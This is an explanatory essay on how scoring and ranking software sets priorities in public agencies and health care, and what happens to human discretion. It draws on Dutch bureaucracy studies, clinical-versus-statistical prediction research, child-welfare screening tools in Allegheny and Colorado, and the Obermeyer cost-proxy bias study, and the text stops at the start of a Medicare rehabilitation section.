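# Algorithms that set priorities and organise work, and what happens to human judgement in institutions

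## How software comes to set priorities

A priority-setting system is software whose output determines which cases, tasks or people get attention, and in what order. Public agencies use such systems to rank reports of child neglect, select tax returns for inspection and sort jobseekers. Hospitals use them to select patients for extra care, and delivery companies use them to assign orders. The practice long predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. The Illinois parole board published a scoring method for prisoners in 1928, and the Dutch student-grants office began to mechanise its work in the mid-1960s. Since then, institutions have left more of the ordering to software, and they now use language models, which read and write ordinary text, alongside scoring formulas and fixed rules.

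Software can take part in an institution's work in five ways. It can carry out a task that a person has already decided on, as the first computers in the Dutch grants office did when they stored student records and printed the officers' decisions. It can recommend an outcome, which an official then accepts or rejects. It can rank cases so that staff handle the highest-ranked ones first. It can allocate work, assigning some cases to particular people and leaving others unassigned. The newest systems, usually called AI agents, can also choose their own next task. They are built on language models and use tools to pursue a goal over many steps.

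A recommendation concerns a case that somebody already has open, whereas ranking and allocation determine earlier whether anybody opens it. Large agencies often combine several of these functions in one system. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the mid-2010s the Dutch tax authority decided about 90% of citizens' 11 million annual returns by computer, while fraud-risk rules set the rest aside for officials. The officials had full authority over each return they received but no part in choosing which ones they saw.

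### From an aim to a queue

Setting priorities with software starts with a stated aim, such as protecting children or collecting the tax that people owe, which usually comes from a legislature or the head of an agency. Nobody can compute an aim in that form, so someone has to find a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system predicts in place of what the institution cares about. A child-protection agency might predict whether the same family will be reported a second time within a year, and a health insurer might use cost in place of illness. Analysts tend to make this choice, because it depends on what the records contain.

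Developers then turn the proxy into a score. They choose past cases and variables and fit a formula, which the software uses to score each new case. They also need a threshold, the score above or below which staff treat a case differently. Setting it means deciding how many wasted investigations the institution will accept for each serious case it catches. Management should decide this, but a developer may already have done so. The scores and threshold produce a queue, whose order also depends on rules, usually written by programmers, about ties, waiting times and which team takes which cases. The budget limits how many cases staff can open in a week, so if more cases than that meet the threshold, the budget determines the effective cutoff.

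Translating a law into code can require choosing how to interpret it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the designers of the Dutch student-finance software chose one reading of the rules on travel expenses when they turned them into an algorithm. That reading applied to every student in the system until an administrative court rejected it.

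When an institution buys a language model, the vendor gains a part in its decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) separates three levels of control: the vendor trains the model toward values of its own choosing, the customer writes the instructions and the workflow, and the employee asks the question. To test how much influence the vendor's training leaves to the customer and employee, Park gave four models 20 invented management dilemmas with two options each, along with tasks that asked for a ranking of stakeholders. In a comparison of Meta's Llama before and after the vendor's training, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to, and it put different stakeholders first. Park also calculates that moving a model to an even split between two options takes about three times as large a departure from its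 default behaviour, in an information-theoretic measure, if it favours one option 99 times in 100 by default than if it favours that option 90 times in 100. These are laboratory scenarios, and for the commercial models Park could only infer the constraint from the rigidity of their responses. Still, a customer who asks such a model to sort cases may get an order of importance that no one at the institution chose.

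### A hotline with 1,000 reports

In an invented example, a hotline receives 1,000 reports a week and has the staff to investigate 200. One hundred of the reports are serious, and the 200 that the software scores highest include 70 of these. Picking 200 reports at random would find 20 serious ones on average, so the ranking finds three and a half times as many with the same staff.

Now suppose that the hotline employs a reviewer who never makes a mistake. She reads all 200 reports in the queue, closes the 130 that are not serious and acts on the other 70. Thirty serious reports remain among the 800 that nobody opened, and she cannot find them by reading the queue more carefully. The agency's statistics will not reveal them either, because its records contain only the 200 investigations and 70 confirmed cases, a respectable 35%. If the developers refit the formula on those records, they learn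 more about the kind of report that the formula already favours.

The agency can measure what it misses by giving 20 of the 200 places to reports drawn at random from the unopened 800. If 30 of the 800 (3.75%) are serious, a sample of 20 will find an average of 0.75 serious reports a week, or 39 a year. In nearly half of all weeks the sample will contain none, so a manager who judges the sampling after a month may well conclude that it is pointless. After a year, with 39 serious reports found in 1,040 draws, the agency can estimate that it misses between 21 and 39 a week, with the usual 95% margin of error.

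The sample takes the places of 20 ranked reports. At the queue's average rate, those reports would contain seven serious cases. The true number is probably lower because they come from the bottom of the queue, but if the score works at all, it is higher than the 0.75 found by sampling. The agency therefore helps somewhat fewer children this week to learn what its ranking overlooks, and a hard-pressed office could understandably decline.

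A supervisor who sorted the reports by hand would also leave 800 unopened, and might miss more than 30. But a single formula passes over the same kind of family every week, while several supervisors would miss different ones, so one supervisor might notice a family in May that another had passed over in March.

Scoring reports also raises a question of power. In the early 1960s, American political scientists were arguing about who governed their cities, and one school looked at who won when a council or mayor made a decision. Its critics described a second face of power, held by people who don't need to win a vote because they can keep the matter from coming up. A low score keeps a report from coming up in the same way, whether or not anyone intended it. Because no official has turned the report down, there is no refusal to explain or appeal against.

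Institutions accept this because they have little choice but to filter information. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, explained why in a 1971 essay that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) quotes at length. Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to ration that attention. Simon concluded that a computer or a new office unit relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out, and that a good management information system cuts the time managers spend receiving information. By that standard the hotline's ranking succeeds because it leaves 800 reports unread, though leaving them unread is also its drawback.

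### Discretion and the people who design it

Before software sorted cases, front-line staff did much of the sorting themselves. Discretion is an official's or worker's freedom to decide a case on its own facts. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that this discretion makes policy. Welfare workers, police officers and tax inspectors, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, have too many cases, and their rules never quite fit. The routines they invent to cope become, in effect, the policy that citizens experience. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on Lipsky and Simon to explain that officials need discretion in practice because nobody can write instructions that cover every case.

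Bovens and Zouridis traced how officials lost their discretion in the Dutch student-grants office. Officers there once knew most of their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing. They also awarded women less than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes, and one head of department who saw an applicant arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers gradually narrowed this discretion. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it, and by the early 1980s an officer could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then fixed the assessment in detail. After that, the software decided, clerks typed in forms, and an official looked at a case only if the student objected.

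Speeding fines changed in the same way, and faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system that replaced this, cameras record the number plate, a central agency's computers issue a fixed fine, and a missing sign is no longer grounds for reducing it.

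Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion has moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who now decide what a vague term means or which databases to link. Their choices apply to every case at once. They limit the claim to what they call decision-making factories, large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules, and leave open whether it holds for teaching, nursing or policing. In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues added data analysts to the list, because analysts now work out which kinds of case count as risky. They also judged that IT engineers' room for choice had grown since 2000. However, they report research suggesting that discretion did not simply transfer from officials to designers. One study of Dutch agencies found that officials kept their freedom to interpret but exercised it out of sight, and inspectors with new enforcement software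 found strategic ways to protect theirs. Staff who still enter the facts of a case can also influence the result.

Somebody has to make the choices whether they rest with officials or with software designers, but designers can at least write theirs down. A court or a parliament can then examine one rule instead of thousands of individual decisions. Against this, Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that differences between officials are useful. A strict caseworker and a lenient one correct each other, and occasionally one of them questions an instruction. Better information processing does not replace that variety and may well reduce it.

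### The evidence for the formula

The strongest reason for handing priorities to software is that people are rather poor at prediction. Psychologists have compared human and mechanical prediction for most of a century. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, begin their account with the Illinois parole study of 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they were undecided about a sizable share of the men.

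In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades using test scores, an eight-page form on each student's home and hobbies, a personality inventory and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. By 1954, when Paul Meehl published the book that made such comparisons famous, there were about 20 of them, and the statistical method had equalled or beaten the expert in all of them.

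Grove later collected 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to company bankruptcy. He counted a result as a win only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula won in 64 studies, the expert in 8, and the other 64 were about even. In most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the reverse was never true. Training and experience made little or no difference. The eight studies the experts won had nothing in common that would identify a field where human judgement does best. A tie is also a reason to use the formula, since it is usually cheaper to run.

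Consistency is another argument for automation. Grove and Meehl count a procedure as mechanical only if it always gives the same prediction from the same facts. The Dutch grants officers could award different sums to two students in the same situation. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. Applicants without charm or connections also benefit, because details such as who came by car can no longer influence the decision.

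Grove and Meehl reject the common reply that sensible professionals use both methods. They write that both have a place in research, but that someone with a set of facts about one applicant must still choose how to combine them into one prediction. Their evidence on that choice is persuasive, and an institution that prefers unaided judgement for forecasting a defined outcome should be able to explain why.

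Each of these studies begins after somebody has defined the outcome to predict. Burgess's count forecast whether a man would succeed on parole, but it did not show how a board should weigh that prospect against the gravity of the crime. If the chosen outcome is the wrong proxy, a more accurate forecast sends staff to the wrong cases more reliably. Burgess also had outcomes only for men the board had released, much as the hotline has them only for reports it opened.

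Two other gaps in Grove's comparison matter for offices that rank cases. Grove left out studies in which experts could reserve judgement but the formula had to judge everyone. This exclusion is fair when comparing accuracy, but a large part of the purpose of discretion is to let officials put a file aside until somebody has made a telephone call. Grove also compared experts with formulas, and did not measure how well officials decide after seeing a score, which is how most public agencies work today.

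The evidence also does not carry over to language models without further work. The best results in Grove's collection came from weighted sums of a few variables. A language model can give different answers to the same case, which is why Park treats its output as a spread of recommendations. A model whose answers vary in this way would not count as mechanical under Grove and Meehl's own test.

### Keeping a person in the process

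Institutions usually respond to these doubts by giving a person some part in the decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The safeguard in both is the override, a person's decision to depart from what the system recommends. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, commonly weakens this safeguard. So does rubber-stamping, which is human approval that changes nothing because the reviewer lacks time, information or authority.

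The two weaknesses call for different remedies. Training might help a reviewer who trusts the software too much, but it does not help one who has forty seconds per file or no power to overrule it. The Dutch grants officers of the early 1980s look like an early case of rubber-stamping. They remained formally responsible for every award, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". The later system for speeding fines did not even have a human on the loop, since a person looked at a case only if the driver appealed.

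Park borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, which belongs to whoever signs, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and proposes the options. A manager who picks from a list that a system has drawn up may hold only formal authority. Schmitz and Bryson do not regard this as inevitable. They argue that where nobody answers for an outcome, somebody designed the institution or the software that way. One of their conditions for using AI in government is that the people who work with a system can verify that it functions correctly. This is demanding for a ranking, because those people need access to the cases the system left out, through a random sample or some other route.

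In November 2025, Canada published a register of the AI systems in its federal administration, which made it easier to study how governments describe the role of people in using such systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. About 39% of the systems were in production and 44% were still in development, and about 86% were for the government's own staff. Officials describe most of them as tools that improve efficiency and leave decisions to trained employees. In security screening, for instance, the software flags areas of concern and an officer decides.

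Das and colleagues accept that description but point to what comes before the decision. Many of the entries concern triage, flagging or ranking. The border agency scores low-value parcels for risk, and the employment department looks for benefit cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. An analyst remains free to pursue or dismiss any flag, but whoever defined the signal has already judged what deserves a look. The entries contain little about how the signal was defined or about the staff who receive the output. They rarely mention how employees learn to interpret a score or recognise a failure, and many describe error-prone work such as classification without mentioning error.

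Because the researchers studied the register entries and not the offices, a missing line about training does not prove that staff are untrained, but it does mean that a citizen cannot find out. The clearest case is Fuzzy Search, a border-agency tool that produces ranked matches and security flags for travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues could not establish from its entry whether an officer who sees a flag may ignore it, must act on it, or acts on it out of habit.

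## Child-protection hotlines: which reports are investigated

The invented hotline has a real counterpart in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, the county's call screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of suspected neglect, to help decide which families to investigate. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse in the legal sense, such as physical or sexual abuse. The county may investigate or close the remaining reports, which concern a risk of harm. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017), it received more than 10,000 such calls in 2016, some of which reflected poverty more than danger to a child.

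### How the Allegheny tool works

Before 2016, screeners searched the county's records on each household themselves. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in a review of research on risk-scoring tools, writes that screeners could not read and interpret everything in the time they had. It adds that screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. These risk levels are presumably the tool's own estimates, so the figures show how far screeners differed from the tool, not how often they were wrong.

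A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the model from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014. The team could choose from about 800 items of data on demographics, earlier contact with child protection, welfare benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The first version predicted both whether a child would be reported to the hotline again and whether the child would be removed from home. The county later stopped using further reports as a proxy for serious abuse or neglect, because families can be reported for other reasons. The model now estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

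The software converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20, each number covering a twentieth of the children in the historical data. Under the original rules, a removal score of 18 or more for any child made the report a "mandatory screen-in", which a screener could close only with a supervisor's approval. The county has since set defaults for both high and low scores. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, the screener sees a high-risk label instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven, the software preselects closing the report. Intake supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do.

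Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot influence their view of the family. The Associated Press found that families and their lawyers may not see it either. But a screener handles every report before anyone decides on it, so a low score does not hide a family the way the invented hotline's ranking hid 800 reports.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

A technical fault, discovered some time after the launch, had caused database queries to return zeros for some of the model's inputs, including parts of a family's child-welfare history, so screeners had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, since it would have been unethical to show screeners wrong scores deliberately. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those the screeners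 had seen. Their data ran from January 2015 to December 2017 and covered 11,802 reports on which screeners had a real choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

The tool changed which reports screeners chose to investigate. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the rate rose from 58% to 71%. Screeners did not always follow the label, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to close a labelled report without investigating it. They investigated 66% of the reports that carried the label on screen, and only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

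An understated score is the more dangerous error, since it can lead staff to leave a child at risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The findings supported the screeners' choices, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the understated reports they visited, compared with 15% of the rest. Screeners were worse at spotting exaggerated scores, and treated those reports noticeably differently only in the highest band.

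Screeners investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label at much the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the label had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, the rate should have fallen back for reports that lost the label through the fault, but it did not. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in policy or in the type of call that would explain the rise. Perhaps the tool's arrival made screeners read family histories more carefully in general, which would fit what later happened in Colorado.

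The screeners avoided the worst of automation bias and corrected individual decisions, but they seem never to have identified the fault. They saw only the score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed the zeros if the screen had displayed them, but that a tidy summary might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records. They attribute the good result partly to those records, which remained available and correct, and partly to the screeners' experience, since they had learned to make these decisions without a score.

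### Racial gaps, and the tool since 2016

Even the correct score may treat groups differently. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone and found that the screeners reduced the racial disparity. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) attributes the reduction to overrides of erroneous decisions. One screener quoted in GroupLens' summary of the study (2022) consulted criminal and medical records only for evidence that parents abused drugs, and said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

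The county credits the tool with narrowing the gap. It cites research by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, the last two of whom worked on the tool. They compared decisions before and after the launch, using reports that the tool did not affect as a control. They estimated that among the highest-risk reports, the difference in investigation rates between Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at an earlier period and did not find that the tool significantly changed disparities in either direction.

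The favourable estimate is compatible with Cheng's finding. Rittenhouse compared screeners with and without the tool, whereas Cheng compared screeners who had the tool with the tool alone. A score can help screeners treat families more equally even if decisions based only on the score would be less equal than theirs.

The county still uses a later version of the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) finds that screeners became much more likely to investigate reports with the high-risk label. Yet the share of investigated families that the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. Other causes may explain part of that fall, because acceptance also declined among the abuse reports that the county must investigate anyway.

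Los Angeles and several Colorado counties have adopted similar systems, and more may follow. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an investigation hostile to such tools, describes a federal programme offering up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 for predictive analytics in child welfare.

### The Colorado experiment

Comparing decisions before and after an algorithm's launch cannot establish whether children are safer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer. The figures here come from the paper's February 2026 revision unless stated otherwise.

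In that county a hotline worker writes down the allegation, and a team of about five social workers, including a supervisor, usually discusses it the next weekday morning. They look up the family's records and talk until they all agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of reports. Many of the families they don't investigate never learn that anyone reported them.

Vaithianathan's research centre built the county's tool too. It predicts how likely a child is to be removed into foster care within two years, mostly from the household's past involvement with child protection, and leaves out race, ethnicity and disability. If one child was later removed and another was not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time. The probability of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15, and 48% at a score of 20. The model does not use the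 current allegation. Teams heard the allegation read aloud before someone, typically the supervisor, looked up the score, and they had no default or threshold for deciding what to do next.

From November 2020 to March 2022, a random draw decided for each household whether the team could see the score. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports and involved about 170 workers. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again, so the trial compared having the tool throughout with never having it. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which include children whom nobody visited. This let them examine the closed reports that an agency's own statistics miss.

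The researchers had registered six hospital measures in advance as signs of possible maltreatment. The table gives the average number of visits per child without the tool and the estimated change with it. The p-value is the probability of estimating a change at least that large if the tool had no effect.

| Hospital measure | Visits per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
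| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

Injury admissions fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. Grimon and Mills had put the fall at 29% in an earlier version of the paper, from January 2025. All six measures improved, but none of the improvements is statistically significant on its own by the conventional standard (a p-value below 0.05). An index that combines the six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The researchers did not specify in advance either the index or the analysis behind their most striking result, a 60% drop in the share of children with extreme levels of harm.

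This evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The effect holds when the measures are combined in several other ways, and when a technical problem kept the score from a team that should have had it, children fared about as they did without the tool. However, there was no detectable change in the number of further reports or removals. The trial is also part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, although hospitals, not the agency or the designers, recorded the outcomes.

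### Why the teams did well with the score

The teams chose different families at a given level of risk, but they investigated no more families than before and, more surprisingly, no more high-scoring families. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children whom teams selected with the tool, compared with 6% without it. The children whom teams decided not to visit later had somewhat less hospital-recorded harm than such children in the control group. Investigators had visited neither group at that point, so the difference suggests that teams with the tool had become better at judging which children did not need a visit.

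Grimon and Mills think the score, by condensing a long family history into a number, let teams spend less effort looking things up and more on what had changed. The discussion notes offer modest support for this explanation. With the tool, mentions of siblings and custody rose by about 4 percentage points, as did words that separate past from present, such as "prior" and "new". Nearly all of the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted more than 15 minutes. The researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

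The score estimates how likely removal is, whereas the team must judge whether a visit would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had had an investigation in the previous year, and for some of them another would have added little. A child with no history may need a visit at once because of what the caller has just described.

Grimon and Mills calculated how the children would have fared if software had sent investigators to the 30% with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the software, the children would have done no better than they did with the teams that had the tool. The difference was within the margin of error, so the paper's claim that people and software together would outperform automation is stronger than this calculation supports.

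They also considered a rule like Allegheny's, which makes investigation the default above a threshold score. When teams worked without the tool, children who scored 20 but were not investigated went on to suffer well above average harm, and such a rule might have led teams to investigate some of those cases. With the tool, most of that excess harm disappeared, so the rule would have added little.

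The tool also seems to have made decisions about whom to investigate fairer. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were comparable. But only 170 Black children took part, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in hospital-recorded harm also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount. Earlier versions of the paper reported that result as highly significant because of an error in a software routine.

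*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second trial, which randomised access to a risk score across 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later maltreatment referrals fell. The trial found no evidence of wider racial disparities. The supervisors' decisions moved closer to the score, whereas the Colorado teams used a score without following it, so the benefit does not seem to depend on staff responding in one particular way.

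### Objections to the score

Public records contain more about families who depend on public services, and the model may treat a record of receiving benefits as a sign of risk. The county replies that screeners used the same records less consistently before the tool existed, and that the usual alternative, a checklist completed by a caseworker, is open to error and subjective judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' treatment of high-risk reports did not vary with neighbourhood poverty, which suggests that screeners did not override the tool more readily for better-off families. This does not show whether poor families receive higher scores to begin with. Grimon and Mills calculate that in Colorado, letting software decide alone would have led to investigations of significantly more low-income and Hispanic children than when staff decided without it. The objection is therefore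 serious when a score alone decides which reports are investigated, but weaker when staff can correct it.

There is less evidence about disabled parents. Allegheny's tool uses behavioural-health records, so a diagnosis or treatment could raise a parent's score. The PMC Intelligence Desk reports that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings. WPXI's *Federal judge clears family’s federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF* reports that a judge has let a couple with intellectual disabilities proceed with a suit alleging that the county took their baby because of those disabilities. The suit concerns the conduct of caseworkers and supervisors, and WPXI does not link it to the tool. The county responds to general ethical concerns by citing an independent review that found the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate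 than earlier methods. But a tool can be more accurate on average and still make errors that fall mostly on one group, and parents who cannot see their scores can hardly show that this has happened to them.

The most basic objection is that removal is not the same as harm. An agency and a judge decide whether to remove a child, and they may intervene in one family but not in another where the danger is equal. The objection was common enough for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services to include it in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Grimon and Mills explain that the designers chose removal because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's own data.

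Hospital data provide a better defence of the risk scores. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) quotes the commentator Dee Wilson, who reports that the 5% of children with the highest scores had almost three times the injury rate of the lowest-scoring half, and ten times the combined rate of abusive injury, self-harm and suicide. In Colorado, children with higher scores also had more harm recorded by hospitals.

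These figures show that the score contains information about danger, but they do not answer the objection, because they do not show that two children in equal danger receive equal scores. The county's descriptions of the score also do not clearly distinguish removal from harm. Its 2024 review describes the prediction as removal by a judge, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years".

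### What gave the staff an advantage

In both counties, people had information that the model lacked. Colorado's teams knew what the caller had said, and Allegheny's screeners knew this too and could see the original records, which were right when the score was wrong. The Colorado agency had deliberately limited its model's inputs. Grimon and Mills suggest that this limit reminded workers of what only they could contribute, and that giving a model more data may not improve decisions when a person makes the final choice.

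Understanding how the model works seems to matter less than expected. Colorado's workers knew what went into the score, but in Allegheny, Anna Kawakami and colleagues found in 2022 that screeners did not know which data the tool used, and that some reran it with slightly altered details to work out its logic. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges this and plans better training, as well as feedback on which overrides help. Allegheny's staff had still made sensible corrections during the fault, which suggests that access to independent facts can partly make up for not understanding the model.

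Staff also needed permission to disagree with the tool, and time to do it. The Colorado teams had full authority to depart from the score, and more than a quarter of their discussions lasted at least 15 minutes. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's agreement to close a report with the mandatory label, yet about a third of those reports were not investigated. Even so, some of the screeners Kawakami interviewed felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. An agency that cut discussion time or discouraged overrides could lose much of the benefit, even with the same software and staff.

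Screeners' experience is harder to preserve. The Allegheny screeners who compensated for the faulty scores had learned to read a family's records before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether screeners who started afterwards would do as well, and each year more of the county's screeners will never have done the job without a score.

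## Health care: which patients get extra help and how long care lasts

Allegheny's screeners handle every report, whatever its score. In health care, software often sorts patients before there is a request for staff to handle. Hospitals and insurers use it to search their records for patients who might need extra help, and the patients it doesn't select receive no refusal. Insurers also use software later, to forecast how long a patient will need care and to check doctors' requests for approval.

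### Cost in place of illness

Care-management programmes give people with complicated illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems buy software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, this kind of software scores about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products.

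The software predicted a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims. Its inputs included diagnoses, procedures, medication and costs, but not race. Health systems used the prediction as a measure of need. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy because insurers record it precisely, sick people usually cost more than healthy ones, and the programmes existed partly to save money.

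But costs are recorded only when a patient gets treatment. Someone who can't take time off work, lives far from a specialist or distrusts doctors will cost less than an equally sick person who attends every appointment. Although everyone in the study had insurance, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A smaller share of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share to emergency visits and dialysis.

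Obermeyer and colleagues used records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the software's inputs and scores as well as data on the patients' later health, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

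To estimate how many places Black patients had lost because of this gap, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted 46.5% is theoretical, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not be available when the software made its predictions.

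A more practical test was to train new models on the same hospital's data and change only what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
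| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness directly nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but predicted cost somewhat less accurately. A health system could defend any of the three models as a way to find people who would benefit.

The usual checks would not have exposed the problem, because they tested how well the software predicted cost, and cost was itself the wrong proxy. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the software's cost forecasts showed little racial bias. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading products, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

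### Why the doctors did not correct it

A clinician who reviews only the patients above a cutoff is in the same position as the reviewer at the invented hotline. She can remove a patient who turns out to be fairly well, but if the place then goes to the next patient on the list, the same score also determines who that is.

The hospital in the study gave its doctors more discretion than that. The system referred every patient above the 55th percentile to a primary-care doctor, with information from the patient's records and a prompt to consider the programme. Doctors could therefore use their judgement for nearly half of all patients, but not for the rest.

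The doctors' decisions made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same number of people at random from each score level, a difference well within chance. It would have been 26.9% if the hospital had taken those with the most predicted illness at each score level. Anyone who could rank the whole list by health could therefore have made much of the correction without changing the score. A doctor considering one patient at a time probably could not do that, or even see that the list as a whole was skewed. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, affected enrolment, so the result does not purely measure the doctors' judgement.

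The people who could fix the proxy worked for the manufacturer. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the company, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Together they tried having the model predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, and left the rest of it unchanged. By the company's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores before the change and 7,758 more after it, a reduction of 84%.

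Those records are now more than a decade old and the finding is historical, but it has since become a standard warning. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) tells evaluators to check whether a model's prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The tools remain common. For *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), researchers gathered views from across the industry, and one insurer reported using algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management. However, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing whether a model in use will produce biased results.

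### A forecast of how long rehabilitation should last

Medicare is the US federal insurance programme for older people. Many of its members choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide coverage. After a fall or an operation, these patients may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying.

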